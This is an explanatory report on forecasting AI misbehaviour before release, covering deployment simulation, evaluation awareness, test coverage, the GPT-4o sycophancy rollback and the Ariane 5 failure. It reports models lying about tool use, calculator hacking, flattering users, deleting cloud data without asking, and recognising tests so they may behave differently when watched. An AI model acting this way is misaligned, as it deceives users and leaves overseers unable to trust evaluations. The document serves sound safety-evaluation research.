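In deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues have an unreleased model write new replies to a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations. The mix of conditions therefore comes from recent use, and nobody has to define the conditions or estimate how common each one is. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier model, follows fixed instructions to grade the replies for known kinds. After release, the new model's replies to real users are graded in the same way, so the researchers can compare the simulation's forecast with the outcome.

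They tried this on releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of forbidden or harmful content, such as hate speech and replies that encourage emotional dependence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

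The sample leaves out people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, temporary chats, enterprise customers, software built on OpenAI's models, the coding agent Codex, and every conversation with an attached file. The simulation's forecasts therefore don't cover these uses.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes (92%), against seven (54%) for deliberately difficult prompts. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were about extremist content. No model failed on any of the difficult prompts in that category, so the prompts predicted no change each time. In use, the failure rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8 and rose again to 4.6.

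Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven, but ten cases are too few to be sure that one is better. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

Williams and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale. This is weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts, and about 0.87 for the assumption that every rate would stay where it had been with GPT-5.2.

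That simple assumption was the stronger baseline. The researchers had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than this baseline did, and the results didn't support it (p = 0.66). The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows rates for six of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

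| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The scoring rule gives common misbehaviours more influence, so a few categories largely decided the result. The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. It also forecast that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth. Without that category, the simulation would have had the better average.

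The simulation also did better where rates changed most. It was more accurate than the old rates in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least half, but in only three of the other nine. A developer can't know before release which categories will change, so it can't use this result to decide when to trust the simulation. Still, the developer is looking for warnings of problems, and using the old rates as a forecast can't provide them because it assumes nothing will change.

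Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved their software and registered a second set after the release but before looking at the results. Later they found and corrected two errors that had favoured the simulation. One had made the difficult prompts look worse at forecasting exact rates than they were. After the correction, the simulation still did better on this measure in six of nine categories, but the researchers say this result should not count as confirmation.

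### Why the simulation missed calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, the browser misuse first seen in GPT-5.1, became three times as common with GPT-5.4, though OpenAI would have expected it to become much rarer. Its rate was 21 times the forecast.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues separated errors in the mix of conversations from errors in the simulated environment. They had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4 itself. Because this mix was right, any remaining gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the environment or from chance. They then isolated the effect of the changed mix by comparing these simulated replies with GPT-5.4's simulated replies to the older conversations.

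Differences between the test environment and the one in use caused most of the largest errors, apparently including this one. If the environments had matched perfectly, no category's forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The errors came largely from the change in f(c), and the change in U(c) added little. The model saw the same conversation in both settings, but different software ran the model. The researchers suspect that the main problem was a difference, since fixed, between the system they used to generate replies and the one that serves users.

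This is good news for OpenAI, because its engineers can fix a simulator more easily than they can predict what people will do. But the changes in use were small because the releases were only months apart and the product stayed much the same. Even so, misbehaviour rates typically varied more while a single model was in service than they did from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from updates to the standing instructions OpenAI gives its models. Williams and colleagues think using only the most recent conversations would probably reduce the error.

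By July 2026 the simulation was a regular part of OpenAI's safety reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more forbidden sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer bad replies about mental health. It gives a median error of 1.2-fold for the simulated environment, but this figure excludes any error from changes in use. OpenAI reports that the median for complete forecasts in the earlier research was 1.5-fold. The company couldn't fairly check its previous forecasts, for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation too much.

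### Models that recognise a test

A model can also detect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. If it behaves well only when it detects a test, it will fail less often in tests than in use, even on the same task. Replaying real conversations as tests largely removes the clues that it is being tested.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from people informally testing the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

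According to the limits from the previous pages, about 95% of real use does not look like a test, compared with at most 1.1% of the transcripts in any traditional group. The ratio M is therefore at least 85, and it is infinite for groups in which the model recognised every transcript as a test. If this recognition determines how the model behaves, these tests provide almost no evidence about its behaviour in use.

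A model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. Statements that its alignment was being tested appeared in 27% of cases in tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% in real use and 0.007% in the simulation. Broader reasoning about graders or oversight appeared in 62% of cases in the scheming tests and 76% in tests for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly), compared with 0.12% in real use. Another model rated this reasoning as often influencing what GPT-5.2 did in the tests, though it could only infer this from the text.

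The problem has since grown. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that GPT-6 Astra stated awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and in 51% at the maximum. Apollo had little time for testing, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that the next version showed still more signs of awareness. Searching a model's reasoning for these signs may also reveal less over time, since GPT-6 Astra has more control than its predecessor over what it writes there.

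A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make it look more dangerous than it is. In the UK institute's hacking exercises, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacked outside targets only because it knew they weren't real, the 60 attacks in 499 runs would overstate the danger. The institute doesn't yet know how much this awareness influenced the model's behaviour.

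### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model acts as an agent. A coding task can involve hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and online services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the result of each command. They gave it the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and results, and read-only access to online services. A third model then tried to tell simulated work from real work. When the second model had none of these aids, the third mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons. With all of them, the figure was 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

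Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used this method on 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. OpenAI treats these results mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers do different work.

Astra also wrote that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had written this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Stated awareness is therefore unlikely to explain Astra's better result, but the check can't rule out unstated awareness. The simulation was also somewhat less convincing than before; the judge mistook Astra's simulated work for real work in 42.6% of comparisons.

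### What past conversations leave out

Williams and colleagues warn that new abilities, new uses, world events and seasonal habits can all make future conversations differ from past ones. The simulation replaces only one reply, so it misses problems that build up as a user and the new model respond to each other. However, early experiments with several replies didn't improve the forecasts.

To find failures too rare to appear in the sample, the researchers suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to cause problems and then reweighting the results, as in the example of long conversations. This would help only if past conversations can trigger the failure.

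The audit for unknown kinds of misbehaviour could also miss rare ones. It found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. The researchers calculated that it should have caught any new kind of misaligned behaviour that occurred in at least one reply in 35,000. The calculation assumes that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit never misses one that appears ten times or more. The main evidence that the audit is this sensitive is that it would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was fairly common.

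### Public conversations for outside auditors

Only the developer has its users' private conversations, so outside auditors need a substitute. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, could serve as one. They had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates in ChatGPT.

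The estimates were rough but informative. About 95% were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, so an estimate of 10 per 100,000 could mean a real rate from about 1 to 110. For three of these models, Williams and colleagues found that WildChat correctly predicted which of two would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The WildChat conversations were at least a year older than GPT-5.1, but they could still reveal a new fault, as the model engaged in calculator hacking about as often on them as in real use.

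Auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the error roughly tripled for replies that concealed uncertainty, because a grader can't easily tell from a confident answer that the model had doubts.

WildChat gave the largest errors on the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll put these errors at about 37 times those in the other categories. The size of that gap is doubtful, because it is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6-fold across all misaligned behaviour. Larger errors in these six categories are still to be expected, since about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations Sheahan and Carroll sampled contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of only a greeting.

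Public conversations let auditors give models from different companies the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 of them to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to provoke dangerous misbehaviour, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically. GPT-5.4 may have favoured OpenAI's own models, though a different OpenAI judge produced nearly the same ranking.

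Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement. Ordinary conversations may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as invented facts and poor judgement about when to refuse. In that case, neither ranking is good evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour.

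## Why test coverage of a general-purpose model has no natural denominator

Testers who can't predict how often each kind of query will occur could instead try to test every kind at least once. To know how far they have got, they need to know how many kinds there are. Test coverage is a fraction:

test coverage = items tested / all items on the list.

Testers can always count the items they tested, but they can count all the items only if somebody has written a complete list.

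### Code and roads have lists

Source code is a finite text, so a tool can count its parts. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains several ways to do this for aviation software. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run. Decision coverage requires every decision, such as the expression in an "if" statement, to come out true at least once and false at least once. Condition coverage requires the same of each separate condition within a decision.

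Their example is a program with two lines:

if x > 1 and y = 0 then z := z / x

if z = 2 or y > 1 then z := z + 1

The single input x = 2, y = 0, z = 4 runs every statement, so it achieves 100% statement coverage. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line, the program would still give the right answer for this input, but it would divide by zero whenever x and y were both zero.

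For the most safety-critical flight software, the aviation standard DO-178B set a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision on its own. For the decision "A or B", three tests are enough: only A true, only B true, and neither true. These tests would normally expose the mistaken "or".

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) generally needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while testing every combination takes 2^n. With 36 conditions, that is at least 37 tests for MC/DC and about 69 billion for every combination. Running all 69 billion would take about 22 years at 100 tests per second. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a survey of five airborne systems that found two decisions with at least 36 conditions.

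Even 100% coverage by all these criteria can leave failing inputs untested. For example, a function that averages two whole numbers by calculating (a + b) / 2 has one statement and no decisions, so a single test with 4 and 6 covers it completely. But if the computer stores whole numbers in 32 bits, there are 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, and for about a quarter of them the sum doesn't fit in 32 bits and the answer is wrong.

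Code coverage also can't reveal code that somebody forgot to write. Under DO-178B, developers therefore first check that their tests cover every written requirement, then measure which code those tests never ran. Coverage measurements can show that the tests missed some of the code, but they can't rule out other kinds of gaps.

The developer of a driverless car can write a list too, because the car's operating domain limits where it may drive. Suppose the list combines five types of road, four kinds of weather, three levels of light and ten manoeuvres by other road users, which makes 600 scenarios. Testers who leave out rain at night miss 50 of them, so their test coverage is 92%.

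Deployment coverage is the share of actual use that the tests represent, with each situation weighted by how often it occurs. If the tests leave out driving in rain at night, their deployment coverage is at most 80% in a city where 20% of driving takes place in those conditions. In a desert city, it could be 99.9%. Both figures assume that one test can represent a whole scenario, although a cyclist can swerve in front of a car at any distance and speed.

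### Counting prompts, tasks or neurons

A chat model accepts any text, so the obvious denominator is the set of all possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and a test of a billion prompts would cover 10^-4,991 of them. Coverage measured this way is practically zero for every feasible test, whether testers chose the prompts carefully or carelessly. Nearly all possible prompts are also gibberish that nobody will ever type. Excluding the gibberish would make the denominator more relevant, but nobody knows how to enumerate the prompts that remain.

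A list of task categories is much shorter, but its length depends on who draws it up. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of tasks that most people find easy. The researchers began with widely shared social media posts about elementary mistakes by leading models, and sorted the mistakes into five broad areas. A pilot set of 500 prompts showed that these areas often mixed several skills, so the researchers split them into 23 narrower abilities, 20 of which have prompts in the finished exam.

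One prompt for each of those 20 abilities would cover 100% of the exam's categories but only 87% of the 23. Neither percentage measures how much of people's use the prompts represent. The exam's category for causal and counterfactual reasoning contains eight prompts, but people can ask about the causes of anything. The categories came from mistakes that people had noticed and shared, so they could also omit a task that nobody has yet seen a model fail.

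The model itself seems more likely to have countable parts. A neural network consists of artificial neurons, each of which computes a number from its inputs. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose number exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. In three networks that recognise handwritten digits, 10,000 test images covered 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons.

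In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on the language model Llama-2 and got a coverage of 97%, 60% or 37%, depending on the threshold. High coverage can also be very easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered close to 100% of neurons, and reports that unusual failures still turned up after coverage was complete.

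A measure called NLC uses no threshold and records how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, show with a single neuron why this isn't coverage in the usual sense. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so more testing reduces the measured coverage. NLC's inventors suggested counting only increases, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. It is 100 if the large outputs come first and 62.5 if the small ones do. The score also has no maximum, so testers can't express it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop.

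Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) also checked whether tests with higher neuron coverage find more failures, in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks that classify images or steer cars, designing some of the sets to activate more neurons. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with finding failures in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Increasing coverage also tended to make the images less realistic. The researchers warn against making coverage the goal of testing, though they don't call it useless.

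Earlier studies had linked high coverage with finding faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) says this link probably arose because the tests in those studies came from a search for inputs that fool the network. That search would have found faults regardless of coverage.

Ren and colleagues found much the same in language models. They altered test inputs in two ways, one that made the model give a wrong answer and one that didn't. Adding the inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than adding the harmless ones. The coverage measures responded mostly to whether an input was new, and hardly at all to whether it caused an error. They reflected variety better, ranking three test sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 comparisons.

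A neuron is a poor substitute for a line of code as a unit of coverage, because what a network does depends on many neurons at once. Counting combinations of neurons doesn't solve the problem. Even if each of 10,000 neurons were simply on or off, there would be 2^10,000, or about 10^3,010, combinations, which is no more useful as a denominator than the number of possible prompts.

### Knowing which inputs the model treats alike

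Testers can't try every possible input, so they group similar inputs and count each group as one. In conventional software, they can often justify this by reading the code. If a ticket program charges one price for people under 18 and another from 18 up, ages 40 and 41 follow the same path, so testing one also covers the other.

Nobody can yet establish from a language model's weights that it will handle two prompts the same way. How similar the prompts look to a person is an unreliable guide, as the experiments with reworded requests showed. Kim and colleagues point out that two images that look the same to people can produce very different outputs in a network's neurons, and that the reverse also happens.

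To confirm that a model treats 1,000 prompts alike, testers would have to try all 1,000, so grouping them would save no work. They could try a random 50 and use the results to bound the average failure rate for the group. That bound is useful, but a few of the other 950 prompts could still fail every time.

Humanity's First Exam measures how far success on one prompt carries over to its neighbours. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four closely related variants. In one family, a model sees a neon sign and must list the colour of a particular letter in each word. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 86%. One weaker model met this standard for only 19% of families, although it could solve nearly all of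 them at least some of the time.

Some drop is inevitable when several answers must all be right. Four independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being right, are all right only 89% of the time. The researchers also kept only starting prompts that had caused at least one error in a panel of five models, so the scores aren't failure rates for ordinary use. But they show that testers can't assume a model will get a whole family of easy questions right because it got one right, even when they wrote the family to test a single skill.

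### Estimating the share of use that a sample missed

Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch insects in a rain forest and want to know how much of the insect population belongs to species missing from the catch. Alan Turing suggested a solution to the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in *The population frequencies of species* (1953). The Good-Turing estimate is

share of future cases of an unseen type ≈ n₁ / N,

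where N is the size of the sample and n₁ is the number of types that occur in it exactly once.

The estimate works because the next case to arrive is in almost the same position as a case removed from the sample. A removed case would be new if no other case in the sample had its type. This is true of n₁ of the N cases, so the chance that the next case is new is about n₁ / N.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this to software. The "insects" were test inputs generated automatically by a fuzzer, and the "species" were the paths those inputs took through the code. In trials on six programs, totaling 8.2 months of running time, the estimates were reasonably accurate.

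Suppose the company draws 10,000 of its users' conversations at random and sorts them into types, and 400 types occur exactly once. The estimated share of future conversations that belong to types not in the sample is 400 / 10,000, or 4%, which is about 40,000 of the next million. Böhme calls the remaining 96% "sample coverage", a term from ecology.

This seems to give deployment coverage without a complete list of types, but the answer depends on how finely the company divides them. Here are some invented figures for the same 10,000 conversations:

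| What defines a type | Types seen once | Estimated share of use of unseen types |
|---|---|---|
| Broad subject, such as health | 0 | 0% |
| Subject and task, such as comparing two medicines | 400 | 4% |
| Subject, task, language and length | 3,500 | 35% |
| Exact wording | 9,900 | 99% |

Dividing conversations into finer types pushes the share of use that the sample misses towards 100%, because almost every conversation is unique in its details. The company could truthfully report that its sample misses none of its use or nearly all of it. The best row for predicting failures would be the one where the model treats all conversations of the same type alike, but the company doesn't know which row that is.

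Böhme's fuzzing has a more natural unit, because a tool can record the path each input takes through a program. The tester still decides whether to count paths, branches or something else. The estimate also applies only to further inputs from the same fuzzer, not to how customers will use the program.

A type counts as seen after a single conversation, which is very little evidence about how the model handles it. If the model passes the only test of a type, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate for that type is still 95%.

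### A failure that was not on the list

Testers also need a list of possible failures, because a test counts only the outcomes its graders look for. Sycophancy was missing from OpenAI's list when the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

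Before release, OpenAI tested the model on questions about mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests focused on harm that malicious users might cause directly, but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of real users and compares the results, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

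OpenAI went ahead with the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

The A/B test came close to the right mix of inputs, since real users supplied them. But it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. A user who enjoys flattery may reward it on all three, so the failure could count as a success in the results. The update's training had also added a reward based on the same thumbs ratings, so the test partly measured the kind of approval the model had been trained to win. OpenAI believes that adding this reward, along with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

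In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Short-term feedback can miss harm because a person may like an agreeable answer today but be worse off after a month of such answers.

Before this failure, OpenAI's staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But they hadn't made it a test that a release had to pass. OpenAI said it would add one, which addresses sycophancy but doesn't show how many other kinds of failure still lack a test. Applying the Good-Turing estimate to kinds of failure wouldn't show that either, because graders can count only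 the kinds they recognise.

### Using actual conversations as the denominator

A developer could reply that it doesn't need any of these lists of inputs, because it knows how many conversations its users had last month and can draw 10,000 of them at random. Last month's conversations are then the denominator, and each kind of use appears in the sample about as often as it did among those conversations, without anyone having to define the kinds. OpenAI's deployment simulation comes close to this.

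The reply is correct about the average failure rate. If the model passes on all 10,000 conversations, and the graders recognise every failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate across that month's use below 0.03%. This holds even if 4% of use belongs to types that the sample missed, because the 400 types that occurred once act as a random sample of the rare types. The model passed on all 400, so the rule of three puts the failure rate for unseen types below roughly 3/400, or 0.75%. Multiplying that by 4% gives 0.03% again.

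A hand-picked test of the same size offers no such protection, because it includes only the rare types that testers thought of, and these may differ greatly from the ones nobody thought of.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses the Good-Turing estimate as a limit on failures. If no input has exposed an error so far, the next error would be a new type, so its probability can't exceed the probability of meeting any new type. In the example, that limit is 4%, which is much weaker than the 0.03% limit from counting passes.

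Weighting by use doesn't show that the model is safe for every kind of use. Suppose one query in a million asks for help with a dangerous experiment. Testing that kind of query adds only 0.0001 percentage points to deployment coverage, so a developer trying only to raise the figure would test almost any other kind first. At a billion queries a day, even 99.99% deployment coverage leaves 100,000 daily queries that the tests don't represent. If the worst harm is concentrated among them, the developer has to look for it deliberately and can't use the weights to decide where to look.

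The denominator also shifts as people's habits change. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of even a year earlier. A random sample of the previous year's conversations, however large, would have underrepresented the use in which a sycophantic model could do the most damage.

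## Ariane 5 Flight 501: reused software outside its original range

Engineers can calculate a rocket's path before launch, so they know its conditions of use far better than a company knows its users' future conversations. The European rocket Ariane 5 still failed on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because a component that had worked on the older Ariane 4 failed on a trajectory nobody had tested it on. The rocket was carrying four scientific satellites (European Space Agency, *Flight 501 failure*, 1996). Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, put the loss at about $370 million and the delay at a year.

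### Forty seconds of flight

ESA and the French space agency CNES appointed an Inquiry Board of independent experts to find the cause. The board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the rocket's two inertial reference units, which measure its movements and orientation. The units had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other ran as a backup. The main computer used data from the active unit to steer the engine nozzles.

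Before launch, each unit must align itself by working out which way is down and which way is north. The alignment function assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless after lift-off. It kept running in flight because of a requirement more than ten years old. If an Ariane 4 countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team had to be able to restart it without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. The function therefore ran for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, to give the ground equipment time to regain control.

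Launch teams used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The Board presumed that, without a proven need, nobody wanted to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

| Seconds after main engine ignition | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The units enter flight mode, and alignment continues |
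| 7.5 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | The backup unit fails, then the active unit |
| 39 | The rocket breaks up |
| 47 | Alignment would have stopped |

The alignment function calculates a number called the horizontal bias, which depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. The software converted this number from a 64-bit floating-point format to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 29 seconds after lift-off, the number exceeded this limit, and the conversion caused an error.

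The unit's specification required it to report a failure, store the details and shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit shut down first. The active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit was sending diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket veered more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the boosters separated from the main stage, and the self-destruct system activated as designed.

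Searchers recovered both units from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad, and the Board read the details of the error from the units' memories. Engineers also reproduced the failure by running the unit's software with the recorded trajectory. The sequence of events is therefore not in serious dispute, although people disagree about what to blame.

### Why the conversion had no protection

Programmers can protect a conversion by adding instructions that handle an oversized value. These instructions take processing time, and the project had limited the workload of the unit's computer to 80%. The developers analysed every operation that could cause such an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias.

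They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had "a large margin of safety". The Board gives no figure for this margin and found no evidence that anyone had checked it against trajectory data. The conclusion was correct for Ariane 4, on which the horizontal bias could not reach the limit during the 40 seconds the function kept running. But if the largest value on an Ariane 4 flight had been 10,000, less than a third of the limit, and the value grew in proportion to horizontal velocity, it would have reached 50,000 on Ariane 5, well over the limit.

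Nuseibeh (1997) argues in *Ariane 5* that the decision was right when the developers made it and became wrong when the requirements changed. He calls this a failure of risk management, because nobody reviewed the decision as the project evolved. Outsiders would have had trouble reviewing it. The Board found no direct reference to the justification in the source code, and the volume of documents had obscured the assumption. Project partners at several contractual levels had agreed to the decision, so it was not one programmer's oversight.

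According to Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* (2020), which is based on an interview with Board member Colin O'Halloran, the developers originally included a guard against oversized values but removed it to reduce the processor's workload. The Board's report says only that they protected four variables and left the other three unprotected. In both accounts, the developers knew the conversion could fail but decided that it wouldn't in practice.

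### What the tests contained

The supplier rigorously tested the inertial unit under environmental conditions beyond those expected on Ariane 5. But nobody tested it with Ariane 5's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory. The tests left out the trajectory mainly because the project partners had agreed to exclude it from the unit's specification.

At a separate facility, engineers simulated complete flights many times, including the normal trajectory, deviations caused by the atmosphere or the rocket itself, and equipment failures. The simulations used much of the real equipment, but software models replaced both inertial units. Other tests connected a real unit to the main computer, but the Board understood that these tests checked only the electrical connections and low-level communication.

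| Test | Real inertial unit | Ariane 5 trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the unit alone | Yes | No |
| Connection tests | Yes | No |
| Simulated flights | No | Yes |
| Ground test the Board described, never run | Yes | Yes |

The engineers tested the real unit and they tested the trajectory, but never together. The project had originally planned to include the real units in the simulated flights by feeding them artificial signals. In 1992 it dropped this plan for four reasons:

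- The units' own tests should already have shown that they worked.
- The electronics that created the artificial signals were not precise enough to test the navigation software properly.
- Engineers could simulate a unit's failures only with a model.
- The unit worked in steps of one millisecond and the simulator in steps of six, which made them harder to connect.

The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still thought it risky to assume that the units' own tests, or their use on Ariane 4, had validated them. It thought it better to accept less precision in the system tests and find out whether the whole system worked together, since engineers could check precision separately by analysis and computer simulation. The first of the four reasons was the weakest, because each level of testing was meant to cover what the previous level could not, and the units' own tests had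 omitted Ariane 5's trajectory even though they could have included it.

A laboratory can't reproduce a rocket's acceleration in all directions, but it can feed a unit the accelerometer signals predicted for a flight while a turntable reproduces the rocket's rotation. The Board found that this test would have exposed the fault. It said, slightly more cautiously, that engineers could have detected the failure by including the units in the simulated flights.

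### Why success on Ariane 4 did not carry over

The inertial unit had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches, according to Furniss in *Flight International*. Even for further Ariane 4 launches, 57 successes establish with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 5% per launch. The alignment function ran for about 40 seconds after each lift-off, so it had run in flight for a total of about 38 minutes.

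Because the horizontal bias could not reach the limit on Ariane 4, a unit with the unprotected conversion was as certain to survive Ariane 4 flights as a unit with protection. The 57 successes therefore gave no reason to believe that the fault was absent, and 57,000 would have given no reason either. As with the chat model's email tasks, the record contained no cases of the new condition. On Ariane 5, however, that condition made up all of the new use, and the failure rate for this fault went from zero to nearly 100%.

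Engineers make a "proven-in-use" argument when they cite a component's past service to justify using it elsewhere. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, say that an informal argument of this kind led the Ariane 5 project to reduce its testing. A sound argument, they say, requires among other things complete records of failures and operating time, and an environment typical of the new use. They note that the change of environment would have invalidated any argument from Ariane 4's record. That record was also far too short, because the standard they cite requires 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure for even its lowest safety level, and 57 launches at their assumed one hour per mission provide 57 hours.

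The same reasoning applies when engineers replace one part of a larger system. *Compositionality in Model-Based Testing* (2023) cites Ariane 5 as an example of how a new part can send untested inputs to the old ones. Although the old parts haven't changed, their earlier test results don't cover these inputs.

### Whether to blame the software

The Board attributed the loss of guidance to "specification and design errors" in the inertial unit's software, and said that the reviews and tests had been inadequate to detect them. It also criticised the project for planning only for random hardware failures. Shutting down a broken unit makes sense if a working backup can take over, but here neither unit had a hardware fault and both ran the same faulty software. The Board recommended that software be assumed faulty until shown to be correct, reversing the project's approach.

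Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, rejected the diagnosis of a software error. He argued that the programmers had correctly implemented the specification they received. In his view, someone responsible for the whole rocket should have told them how large the horizontal velocity could become, since that is a matter of physics. He pointed out that the rocket would have failed the same way if the developers had built the same conversion into a chip. He wanted engineers to prove that the overall design met the rocket's requirements before anyone built the parts.

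In a later article, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, Le Lann reduced the explanation to a single root cause: nobody had specified that alignment should stop at lift-off. The title refers to an imaginary rocket with Ariane 5's technology and Ariane 4's need for alignment in flight. The next two Ariane 5s flew with alignment switched off after lift-off, so the faulty conversion no longer mattered.

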